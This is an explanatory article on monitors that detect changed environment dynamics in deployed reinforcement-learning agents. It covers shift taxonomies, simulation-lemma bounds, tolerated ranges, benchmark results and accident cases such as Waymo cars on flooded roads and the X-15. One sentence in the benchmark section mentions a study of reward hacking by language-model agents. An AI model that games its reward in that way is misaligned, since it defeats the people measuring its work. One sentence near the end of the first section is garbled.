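# Detecting changed environment dynamics in deployed reinforcement-learning agents

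## What it means for an environment's dynamics to change

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to control robots, vehicles and industrial machinery. They usually train the agent in a simulator or under controlled conditions, then deploy it, often with its learned behaviour frozen. The environment's dynamics are the regular ways it responds to the agent's actions, such as how much a given press of the brake slows a vehicle. If the dynamics change after deployment, because the road gets wet, a motor weakens or a load gets heavier, the agent keeps acting in the way that suited the old ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) point out that learned policies tend to behave unpredictably in such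 situations without giving any sign of uncertainty. This has led to interest in monitors, which are separate programs that read the agent's data as it runs and raise an alarm when the dynamics no longer match those in training.

### States, actions and a braking vehicle

The standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a next state s', and the agent receives a numerical reward r for the outcome. The transition model P(s'|s,a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect what comes next. A policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Training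 searches for a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards weighted less than earlier ones.

Take a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 12 m/s and brakes fully when the obstacle is 15 m away. Its state is a pair of numbers, distance and speed. On dry road, where it learned to drive, full braking slows it by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, 144/12 = 12 m, so the vehicle stops with 3 m to spare. On wet road full braking gives only 3 m/s². The vehicle now needs 24 m and hits the obstacle at about 7.3 m/s. (These are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not measurements of a real car.)

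The difference is much smaller within a single control step. A step lasts 0.1 s, so full braking reduces the speed by 0.6 m/s on a dry road and 0.3 m/s on a wet one. Even when nothing has changed, bumps, uneven brakes and sensor error cause small errors in the predicted next speed, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s. The wet road therefore shifts each speed reading by two standard deviations. A single reading that far off is noticeable but could easily be due to chance.

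A trajectory is the record of a run. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for monitors of this kind, represents it as a sequence of entries, each with the state, the action, the reward, the next state and a flag for whether the episode has ended. In the vehicle's first entry under braking, the state would change from (15 m, 12 m/s) to (13.83 m, 11.4 m/s) on dry road and to (13.815 m, 11.7 m/s) on wet road, a difference in position of 1.5 cm after one step.

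A trajectory contains the *observed* state. A real vehicle gets its distance and speed only from radar and wheel-sensor readings, which can be noisy, late or wrong. Theorists call this partial observability and model it by adding an observation o, which has probability p(o|s) in true state s. The policy then has to work from these observations, often with some memory of earlier ones.

### Five places where a change can enter

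With these pieces one can be exact about what "the environment changed" means. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the joint probability of everything that happens in one step and split it into factors:

p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · P(s'|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s')

The chain rule of probability gives a longer product, in which the next state and the reward could also depend on the observation. Two assumptions remove that dependence. The first is the Markov property, under which the dashboard reading does not affect where the vehicle goes next once its true state and the action are given. The second is that the reward depends on what happened and not on the sensor readings. The state factor p(s) is a separate component only at the start of an episode, since every later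 state is the s' of the previous step.

The five factors are the initial-state distribution, the observation mechanism, the policy implementation, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. Wibowo and colleagues define a shift as a difference in at least one of the mechanisms that generate these factors. They built an example of each kind of shift in a gridworld, a 30 × 30 board on which an agent walks past obstacles to a goal. The table lists these examples beside their counterparts for the vehicle.

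| Component | A shift for the braking vehicle | The shift in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Runs start at 20 m/s, when training runs started at 12 | The agent starts on the right side of the board, not at the bottom |
| Observation mechanism | The speed sensor reads 10% low | The agent's field of view slides by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | A cheaper onboard chip rounds the network's outputs coarsely | The software rounds the action scores to a fixed step size |
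| Transition dynamics | A wet road halves full braking | Obstacles that stood still now move one cell per step |
| Reward mechanism | The penalty for hard braking doubles | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 point, down from 10, and the goal pays 1, down from 10 |

A dynamics shift is a difference between the transition model in training and the one in deployment, so the same action in the same state leads to the possible next states with different probabilities. An observation shift is a change in how the agent's readings depend on the true state, while the transition model stays the same. A change in reward matters least for a deployed agent with a frozen policy, because the agent acts the same whatever the reward.

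The policy-implementation row covers changes in how software and hardware execute the policy, such as rounding, network pruning or a different processor. If ordinary learning changes the agent's behavior, its data will change too, but Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift.

In the gridworld, the effect of a change depended on which component changed. Wibowo and colleagues trained several standard learning algorithms, introduced one shift after episode 250 of 400, and let learning continue. When the obstacles began to move, the average success rate fell from 96% to 80% for the algorithm DQN and from 73% to 46% for PPO. When the field of view shifted by one cell, DQN fell to 44%, while PPO rose slightly to 76%. The exact figures deserve little weight because this is a toy environment with five runs per condition and a lot of variation between runs. But DQN did better after the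 first change and PPO did better after the second, so a claim that an algorithm is robust to "distributional shift" is hard to interpret unless it specifies which component changed.

Two borders between the components cause trouble in practice.

Whether an actuator fault counts as a dynamics shift depends on which action the log contains. Suppose the brake servo wears out and applies half the pressure that the policy commands. On a dry road the vehicle then slows by 3 m/s², exactly as it would on a wet road with a healthy servo. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues simulate a stuck actuator and record the commanded action in the trajectory, with the executed action kept in separate metadata that the detectors do not receive. Wibowo and colleagues follow the same convention. They define a as the action before noise, so they classify noise on the executed action as a change in transition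 dynamics. Under this convention, the dynamics include everything that happens after the command. That suits a monitor, because the vehicle needs the same caution over the next two seconds whether the road is wet or the servo is worn, though not the same repair.

Whether a change counts as a change in dynamics also depends on which variables the state includes. The vehicle's state above is distance and speed, so a wet road changes P(s'|s,a). If the state also includes road grip, the transition model is the same on both roads, and the vehicle has entered a low-grip state that it never met in training. Both descriptions are correct. Wibowo and colleagues note that their classification of existing benchmarks follows from the state representation they adopted. They class a static background of a new colour as a shift of the initial state and a moving video background as a shift of the transition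 dynamics, although neither affects how the robot moves. A monitor's specification should therefore list the state variables. The vehicle's list excludes grip, since no sensor on board measures it and the policy has no input for it.

### Unfamiliar states and faulty models

The most common conceptual mistake is to treat an agent's arrival in an unfamiliar state as a change in dynamics. Suppose the vehicle comes out of a long descent at 20 m/s on a dry road, faster than it ever went in training. Full braking still gives 6 m/s², so the dynamics are unchanged, and a formula for them would predict every step correctly. But the vehicle needs 33 m to stop, and it will hit an obstacle 15 m away at nearly 15 m/s, twice the speed of the wet-road collision. Unfamiliar states can be more dangerous than changed dynamics, and a monitor of dynamics alone may give no warning of them. *Action-Conditioned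 Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) makes this point about transition models in general. It also tests a separate score for unusual combinations of state and action, meant for an agent in unfamiliar territory where each transition is still predictable.

Part of the confusion comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and never acts during training. Researchers there use "distributional shift" for the gap between the states in the dataset and the states that the trained policy visits. Wibowo and colleagues classify this as a problem of data coverage. The gap can arise in an unchanged environment, because the trained policy takes different actions from the policy that collected the data.

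Errors in the learned model can also be mistaken for a dynamics shift. The true training dynamics, P, aren't available for monitoring, so engineers fit a model, P̂, to training data and compare its predictions with what happens in deployment. A dynamics shift is a difference between P and the deployed dynamics, P'. A residual, the difference between the predicted next state and the observed one, reflects the difference between P̂ and P', which includes both the shift and the model's error.

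Suppose the training data contain mostly gentle braking, and the fitted model puts full braking at 5 m/s² instead of the true 6. On dry road, the vehicle will then be 0.1 m/s slower than predicted after each step of full braking, even though the dynamics have not changed. On wet road, it will be 0.2 m/s faster than predicted, whereas the difference from a perfect model's prediction would be 0.3 m/s. The same model error produces a spurious signal on dry road and reduces the real one on wet road by a third. Mittag and colleagues, in their paper on transition irreversibility, list other reasons the residual can be large without any change in the dynamics: several likely outcomes from the same state, a network that is too small, and actions whose consequences are hard to learn.

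The two confusions often occur together, because a fitted model is usually least accurate where training data are thin. An unfamiliar state will therefore often produce large residuals even though P still holds there. A large residual at 20 m/s is weak evidence about the road, much weaker than the same residual at 12 m/s, where the training data include thousands of braking steps.

### When the change comes, and in what form

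A change can be present from the start of deployment or begin partway through. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish differences between training and deployment from changes over time within one phase, and allow for both together. The distinction determines which data a monitor can use for comparison. If the road is wet from the first metre, the run has no unchanged part, so the monitor can detect the problem only by comparing the run with training data. If rain starts after ten minutes, the change has an onset, the step at which it begins, and the earlier steps of the run provide a second reference that includes the quirks of this particular vehicle. A monitor that defines normal conditions from the first minutes of deployment will accept a road that was wet all along.

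An environment's dynamics change only when the rules governing it change. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene keeps changing, but the dynamics stay the same because the obstacles follow a fixed rule. The dynamics would shift if that rule changed, for example if the obstacles began to move at random or two cells at a time.

The changes that do begin partway through come in several forms, and *OOD-RL-Bench* gives simple recipes for three of them:

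- **Abrupt.** From the onset, the benchmark multiplies every change in the state from one step to the next by a factor 1 + 1.5σ, where σ is a severity between 0 and 1. At full severity everything moves 2.5 times as far per step. The modified state goes back into the simulator, so the policy's next action already responds to it.
- **Gradual.** The factor climbs in a straight line from 1 to the same final value over 200 steps. This stands for wear, such as lost lubricant or a stiffening joint.
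- **Action-specific.** The factor applies only on steps with one particular command, for instance the main engine of a simulated moon lander. On all other steps the dynamics are as in training. Of the faults that touch actions or dynamics, this was the hardest to detect in the benchmark.

These recipes are physically crude. Multiplying every state change also multiplies the distance travelled, so a vehicle at 12 m/s would cover 3 m in a tenth of a second while its speedometer still showed 12. Real faults are more selective. The wet road is an abrupt change, but it is also action-specific, because it alters little besides the response to the brake. A vehicle that doesn't brake produces the same data as on a dry road, and so does one that brakes gently, since wet tyres can still supply a deceleration of, say, 1 m/s². The change stays dormant, with no trace in the data, until the vehicle brakes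 harder. Worn brake pads are an example of gradual change. If braking deceleration fell from 6 to 3 m/s² over 200 steps, a two-second stop would cover only a tenth of the decline, and each stop would look much like the one before.

Some changes in dynamics can't be seen in single steps. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) add noise to the state before each transition. At the onset, they change only how the noise at one step relates to the noise at earlier steps, and keep its size the same. For the vehicle, suppose that the 0.15 m/s of scatter comes from the road surface. If the errors are independent from step to step, they largely cancel over a 20-step stop and leave the speed uncertain by about 0.67 m/s. If each error retains 95% of the previous one, with the same 0.15 m/s of scatter at any given step, the accumulated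 uncertainty is about 2.6 m/s. Checking each step on its own against the 0.15 m/s would not reveal the change. Strictly speaking, this breaks the Markov assumption, because the next speed now depends on more than the current state and action. The assumption holds again only if the state includes the current noise.

### What "out-of-distribution" refers to

Much of the literature on these monitors calls the problem out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but researchers disagree about what that term covers. The term came from image classification. A survey of that field by Jingkang Yang and colleagues, which both sides cite, distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but their correct labels stay the same, as with a blurred photograph of a cat. In semantic shift, something new appears that no existing label fits. Reinforcement learning has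 no labels, so these terms apply to it only by analogy.

Haider and colleagues want to reserve the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for semantic changes, which they identify with perturbations that change the transition function. They argue that sensor noise only makes the process partially observable, without changing its dynamics, and that the classical methods for it already carry over. They complain that earlier work on OOD in reinforcement learning mostly covers sensor noise, defines the problem narrowly or runs limited tests, though they credit one earlier benchmark with changing gravity and external forces. Their definition also requires a perturbation to be severe. They consider a perturbation minor if any policy would perform as well as it did before, and no one should expect an alarm for that. They concede that separating semantic changes from sensor noise may oversimplify.

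This threshold seems to me... is the more consequential part of the proposal.

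## Working out which changes are dangerous

A deployed machine's dynamics almost always differ from those it trained in. For example, tyres warm up, batteries run down, and passengers get in and out. An alarm at every such difference would be useless, so Haider and colleagues exclude minor perturbations from their definition. Their criterion covers any policy, but a monitor is usually built for just one. Its builder has to know whether a given change makes that frozen policy dangerous, which can't be determined from the policy's own output.

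### Why the policy gives no warning

A policy is usually a neural network, which returns an action for whatever numbers it receives. The vehicle's policy has no input for grip, so at 15 m and 12 m/s it commands full braking on any road. Many policies output a probability for each action. A probability near 1 reflects only how clearly that action outperformed the others in training, so it is not evidence that the action is still safe.

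In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested large pretrained policies that control a robot arm from camera images. In one simulated task, the arm carries a box of cream cheese to a basket while a load of 35 newtons acts on it. The camera cannot see the load, so the policy sends the same commands as on the training robot, and the box falls short of the basket.

The states look ordinary too, at least at first. A speed of 11.7 m/s after one step on the wet road is no more unusual than 11.4 m/s on a dry one. But the excess speed at one step carries over into the next, so it grows by 0.3 m/s every step, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph starts afresh with the next. For about half a second, the wet vehicle still passes only through states from which a vehicle on a dry road could stop. At 9 m from the obstacle it is doing 10.4 m/s, and a vehicle on a dry road would need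 exactly 9 m to stop from that speed. After that it is in states that a competent policy hardly ever reached in training, and by then it is too late to do anything.

Reward doesn't help much either. A simulator can compute reward from facts that no sensor on a real vehicle measures, so many deployed agents have no reward signal. Even if the vehicle had one, it could not use it to detect the danger in time, because each step of hard braking gets the same penalty on both roads and the first reward that differs is the penalty for the collision.

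### How much a small change can cost

The simulation lemma gives a general limit on the damage a change in dynamics can do. It compares the value of one fixed policy in two environments with different dynamics. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration.

The value V(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onwards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, no value can exceed Rmax/(1−γ).

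The lemma also needs a measure of how much two sets of dynamics differ. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if the 0.15 m/s of scatter follows a normal distribution, the speed after one step of full braking from 12 m/s has an 84% probability of being below 11.55 m/s on a dry road and a 16% probability on a wet one. No other event concerning this speed gives a larger difference between the two roads, so the total variation is 0.68.

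Now suppose that for every state and action the next-state distributions P and P' differ by at most ε in total variation, and that the rewards are the same. Write V for the policy's value under P and V' for its value under P'. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards cancel when one subtracts, which leaves

V(s) − V'(s) = γ · (average of V under P − average of V under P') + γ · (average of V − V' under P')

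The first bracket compares averages of the same function under two distributions. V has a range of at most Rmax/(1−γ), and shifting a fraction ε of the probability can change its average by at most ε times that range. The second bracket cannot exceed D, the largest gap between V and V' in any state. So D ≤ γ·ε·Rmax/(1−γ) + γ·D, and solving for D gives

D ≤ γ·ε·Rmax/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the bound is 99. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound allows an almost total loss from a difference of only 1% per step.

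That overstates the worst case by about a factor of two, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show. The derivation above charges a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, as if the same run could go wrong again and again. Lobel and Parr track how much the two state distributions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−ε)^t, which is still 37% after 100 steps, where the cruder count has already used up all the probability. With identical rewards and Rmax = 1 their bound is

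D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

and for the same numbers it comes to about 49.7.

They also give an example that reaches the tighter bound. A machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it works and 0 once it is broken. In training the working machine never breaks, so its value is 100. In deployment it breaks permanently with probability 1% per step, and its value drops to about 50.3. For much smaller changes the two bounds nearly agree (at ε = 0.001 the simple formula gives 9.9 and the tighter bound 9.0), so the simple formula is accurate enough.

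A safety engineer can use the simple bound to rule out danger, in terms of expected reward, when the change is small enough. How small it must be depends strongly on the horizon: moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 makes the bound a hundred times larger at the same ε. The breaking machine also shows that a harmful change can be almost invisible, since its data are identical to the training data until the step on which it breaks.

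The bound is useless for the braking vehicle because, with ε = 0.68, it exceeds 6,700 on a quantity that cannot exceed 100. It drops below 100 only if full braking is within about 0.04 m/s² of 6 m/s², a difference of under 1%, which is too tight a tolerance for a practical monitor.

ε also gives no information about the direction of a change. If new tyres raised full braking to 9 m/s², the total variation from the training dynamics would be 0.68, the same as for the wet road, but the vehicle would stop in 8 m. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems could fail, makes the same point about distributional change, arguing that no distance between distributions rises steadily with the danger unless one specifies which features changed. Detectors that measure only how far the data lie from training have the same weakness.

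Another version of the lemma looks more useful because it replaces the worst case with an average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves it for rewards between 0 and 1, with the average taken over the states and actions that the policy visits and with a constant twice as large. This version correctly assigns no loss to a change in a mechanism that the policy never uses. However, the average can hide a rare accident. If the vehicle brakes hard in one step out of 100,000, roughly one emergency stop in 55 hours of driving, the wet road can lower its expected return by at most about 0.14 out of 100, even though that stop ends in a collision. Expected reward is therefore the wrong measure when the harm is rare and severe, unless the designer set the collision penalty with this in mind.

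### What the braking vehicle can tolerate

A direct calculation works better here because the physics is simple. If a vehicle travelling at speed v with braking deceleration b cannot stop within the distance d to an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at speed √(v² − 2bd). For 12 m/s and 15 m, this is √(144 − 30b), which gives the 7.3 m/s collision on the wet road, where b = 3 m/s².

The policy already brakes as hard as it can, so a better policy could not stop any sooner. The weakest braking that still avoids contact is 144/30 = 4.8 m/s², which is 80% of the dry value. A loss of grip of less than 20% is therefore harmless, and an alarm for it is a false alarm, even though the road has changed.

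| Loss of grip | Full braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.0 | 12.0 | stops with 3 m to spare |
| 10% | 5.4 | 13.3 | stops with 1.7 m to spare |
| 20% | 4.8 | 15.0 | stops just at the obstacle |
| 25% | 4.5 | 16.0 | hits it at 3.0 m/s |
| 40% | 3.6 | 20.0 | hits it at 6.0 m/s |
| 50% | 3.0 | 24.0 | hits it at 7.3 m/s |

Impact speed rises steeply just past the 20% threshold. It goes from zero to 3 m/s over the first five percentage points, then increases by only 4.3 m/s over the next twenty-five. A monitor that reacts slightly too late in this region therefore loses most of its potential benefit.

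The 20% limit also assumes that stopping distance does not vary between stops. If all of the 0.15 m/s of scatter per step were real variation in braking, stopping distance would vary by about 1 m. Half the stops would then end in contact at 4.8 m/s², and roughly one in thirty at 5.4 m/s². These figures are pessimistic because some of the scatter is sensor error, which does not move the vehicle. Still, an average stop fails at 20%, so a team that wants a margin would need a lower limit.

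How much loss of grip is dangerous depends on speed and braking distance as well as on the road. At 13 m/s with the obstacle still at 15 m, the vehicle must decelerate at 5.6 m/s² or more, so it can lose only 6% of its grip. At 12 m/s, if it starts braking 20 m away, it can lose 40%.

### Finding the tolerated range

Most policies have no stopping formula, but an engineer can get the same kind of answer from a simulator:

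1. List the physical quantities that could change in deployment, with the cause of each change and how far it could plausibly go. For the vehicle these include grip, brake pressure, load, slope and the delay between command and response.
2. Define failure as an event with an acceptable rate, such as contact with the obstacle in fewer than one stop in a thousand.
3. Freeze the policy and vary one quantity at a time, in both directions, until the failure rate passes the limit. The values in between are the tolerated range.
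4. Repeat at the extremes of speed and distance, and with several quantities changed together.
5. Write the ranges into the monitor's specification. It must raise an alarm outside them, and an alarm inside them counts as false.

Published robustness tests already cover most of step 3. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a network design for motor control, compares trained policies for simulated humanoid robots without retraining them. It varies friction, the mass of the robot's parts and the payload one at a time, including values beyond the training ranges. The settings in one simulator include friction coefficients from 1.5 to 1.8, masses from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal and payloads from 3.6 to 4.8 kg, and the outcome is whether the robot survives. Because these tests compare designs, they don't have to find the point where each policy fails, but a monitor's specification needs that point.

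The outcome chosen in step 2 can change which disturbances count as dangerous. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), one controller for swinging a pole upright on a cart and balancing it succeeded in all 100 simulated runs without disturbance and all 100 under moderate disturbance, although its average reward was about 11% worse under moderate disturbance. Under severe disturbance it succeeded in 88 of 100. An engineer who defined the tolerated range by reward might have set the limit at the moderate level, even though no run failed there.

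The range of changes a policy tolerates is often wider in one direction than the other. For a simple pendulum, *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) reports that extra available torque did not degrade the policy. The vehicle likewise has a lower limit on braking but no upper limit as far as stopping is concerned. Both directions are still worth testing, because a stronger actuator can make some feedback controllers overshoot and oscillate.

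Testing one quantity at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A 15% loss of grip alone leaves 5.1 m/s² of braking deceleration, and the vehicle stops in 14.1 m. A 5% downhill slope alone reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the vehicle stops in 13.1 m. Together they leave 4.6 m/s², and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since six quantities at ten values each make a million settings. A reasonable compromise is to test combinations of the quantities that affect the same margin, here the stopping distance, and sample the rest at random.

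The safe ranges found by a sweep are only as accurate as the simulator. If it models wet roads badly, it will put the edge of the range in the wrong place. A sweep also misses any quantity that nobody listed. The ranges apply to only one policy, so an engineer has to compute them again after retraining, even when the purpose of retraining was to widen them. A change that is still inside the range can also grow until it falls outside. Brake pads that have lost 15% of their force are safe today, so the loss is worth recording in the maintenance log but doesn't need an alarm.

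### How often changed dynamics break trained policies

AI safety researchers have been concerned about dangerous changes in a system's environment since at least *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which has a section on robustness to distributional change. Its examples are a speech recogniser that trained on clean recordings and is often highly confident in its errors on noisy ones, and a cleaning robot that learned on factory floors and uses the same harsh cleaning materials in an office. The section describes the missing skill as the ability to recognise one's own ignorance, and lists change detection and anomaly detection among the relevant fields.

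A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the concern into a small test called the lava world. An agent learns to cross a lake of lava on a bridge to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. In the test, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training. After a million training steps, two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language-model agents also scored strongly negative on this test before training, but they succeeded after it.

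The lava world is a memorable example of brittleness, but it is weaker evidence about dynamics. The agent sees the whole grid, including the lava, and its moves work as before. Wibowo and colleagues treat a layout fixed at the start of a run as part of the initial state. By that convention, the test puts the agent in an unfamiliar state under unchanged rules.

Direct evidence on changed dynamics comes from later benchmarks. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the algorithm PPO to train a simulated two-legged robot to run, then added random noise to its commands only at test time. This is a dynamics shift because the noise is added after the agent chooses a command, so the same command can have a different effect. In Wibowo and colleagues' table, the return fell from 5,751 to 3,790 with a noise standard deviation of 0.10, a 34% loss, and to 3,072 with 0.15, a 47% loss.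 Observation noise of 0.10 reduced the return much further, to 901, though equal noise levels do not mean equally severe disturbances. The lower returns reflect losses of running speed and efficiency more than of safety. Gu and colleagues found that performance held up better when the same noise was present during training.

They also tested OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, on a four-legged robot under varying gravity and wind and on a hopping robot with varying body shape. It performed much worse than in stable conditions. In these tests the disturbances were also present during training, so the result reflects the difficulty of learning under changing dynamics, not how a frozen policy performs when the dynamics change.

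The same caution applies to the moving-obstacle experiment of Wibowo and colleagues, where learning also continued. A2C's average success fell from 81% to 59%, a drop between those of DQN and PPO. By the last episode, DQN had recovered to 91%, while A2C stood at 44% and PPO at 40%. DQN's recovery came with further learning, which a frozen agent does not do, so its low of 66% is more relevant to deployment, although even then the agent was already adapting.

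The most direct evidence on frozen policies comes from robot arms. Zhang and colleagues tested five frozen policies in simulation under eleven hidden physical changes. The policies succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, and the best reached 35%. They also cite a benchmark that changed physical conditions, table geometry and camera position together, which cut one policy's success rate from 91.8% to 44.2% and another's from 76.8% to 31.6%. Changes in appearance and layout alone lowered success by at most 6 points. The table and camera changes must account for some of the larger drop, but the difference is hard to explain without the physical changes.

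Even within these tests, the size of a change was a poor predictor of how much it hurt performance. When Zhang and colleagues made the objects 100 times heavier, the five policies still succeeded in 55% to 63% of attempts, roughly twice their average success rate under the eleven shifts.

Some policies work just as well after the environment changes. In *RL-100* (2025), a robot trained in the real world to push an object into place kept a 100% success rate without retraining after the researchers substantially altered the surface's friction. Another robot poured water with 90% success although it had trained on nuts. A mistake in these laboratory tasks means only a failed attempt, whereas the same kind of mismatch has led to accidents with deployed controllers. But a monitor that stopped the pushing robot whenever friction changed would have interrupted it unnecessarily.

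## Recorded failures of robots and controllers

No public accident report seems to attribute harm caused by a controller trained with reinforcement learning to changed environment dynamics. The best-documented cases involve a fleet of robotaxis, an experimental aircraft and a rocket. Engineers designed the controllers of the aircraft and the rocket by hand, and it is unclear from the public filing which parts of the robotaxis are learned. The cases are still useful for building a monitor because they show what signs a change leaves in practice and how much time remains to act.

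### Robotaxis on flooded roads

A robotaxi that meets standing water is the closest real counterpart to the vehicle on the wet road. On 20 April 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. Floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo then recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the same driving system.

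Deep water changes a car's dynamics because steering and braking have less effect once the tyres lose their hold on the road. In San Antonio, the useful warning was the water itself, which the car met before its dynamics changed. The sensing worked, but the software responded to the flooded lane by slowing down instead of stopping. A monitor that compares predicted with observed motion cannot detect the change until the wheels are in the water, and by then the brakes may have lost much of their effect.

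The filing doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water. A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) needs 27 m and 3 seconds to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², or 53 m and 6 seconds at the wet-road figure of 3 m/s². Waymo also had an earlier warning, when another of its empty cars had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April.

The filing leaves the cause of the defect and any warning signs blank, and it lists the component as the entire driving system. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) guesses that Waymo over-corrected after earlier cars had stopped in traffic because of small puddles. The evidence is a video on Reddit, so the guess may well be wrong. But it is hard for a car to tell a puddle, which is within its tolerated range, from a flood, which is not, because cameras capture the surface of water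 much better than its depth.

Waymo first responded on the day of the accident, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the cars also had difficulty avoiding flooded streets in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that Waymo paused service in all five cities in May. According to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026), the car in Atlanta drove into a flooded street after Waymo had already issued a software update.

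During heavy rain in San Francisco in November 2026, Waymo cars stopped in or near floodwater and blocked traffic. One stood in a flooded crosswalk, and another idled in the road while instructing its passenger to stay inside. Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m. that day, after cars had got stuck. Five days later, following several days of talks with the city about the forecast, it suspended service at 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

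A forecast gives days of notice, while a car's own sensors give seconds. But acting on a forecast takes every car in the region off the road, including those that would never have met a flood. Handling alarms one by one is harder in a storm, however, because it affects many cars at once. Waymo had already run into this problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left its cars stalled at dark traffic lights. SFist reports that so many cars requested human confirmation at the same time that they overwhelmed the staff. The power cut hadn't changed the physics of driving, but a flood could produce the same backlog of requests.

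According to Waymo data cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026), Waymo's cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million driverless miles. That figure is an average over all conditions, and flooded roads presumably make up a tiny fraction of the miles, so it doesn't show how dangerous floods are for these cars. Waymo has been more cautious about snow. It launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its cars in winter conditions in late November.

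### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft whose response to its controls changed enormously within a single flight. Near the edge of space, its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. Minutes later, on the way down, the same surface movement could turn the aircraft sharply. To handle these changes, engineers gave the third X-15 a hand-designed adaptive controller called the MH-96. It adjusted its own gains, the factors that set how strongly a controller responds to a given error. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, the MH-96 raised the gains until the aircraft showed a small, regular oscillation, called a limit cycle, and then lowered them.

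On 15 November 1967 an X-15 went out of control near Mach 5 at 230,000 feet (70 km) and broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) attributes it to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that altered the vehicle's dynamics and affected the pilot's decisions.

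The table covers the last minute and a half, following Barshi, Statler and Orr's timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time | Event | Seconds before break-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10:33:25 | Ground control assures the pilot that he is a little high but in good shape | 89 |
| 10:33:39 | The pilot reports that the controls seem "squirrelly" | 75 |
| 10:34:01 | The pilot reports a spin | 53 |
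| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive | 24 |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle | 17 |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft breaks up | 0 |

Researchers disagree about how far the controller was to blame. Dydek and colleagues reproduced the aircraft's strange behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the MH-96. They treat the accident mainly as a failure of the adaptive design and offer a replacement with a mathematical proof of correctness. Orr and colleagues give more weight to the interaction of several failures and to poor design of the interface between pilot and machine. The spin began at least 36 seconds before the limit cycle, which supports the second view of how the spin started. The limit cycle may still explain why the aircraft, once out of the spin, never recovered from the dive.

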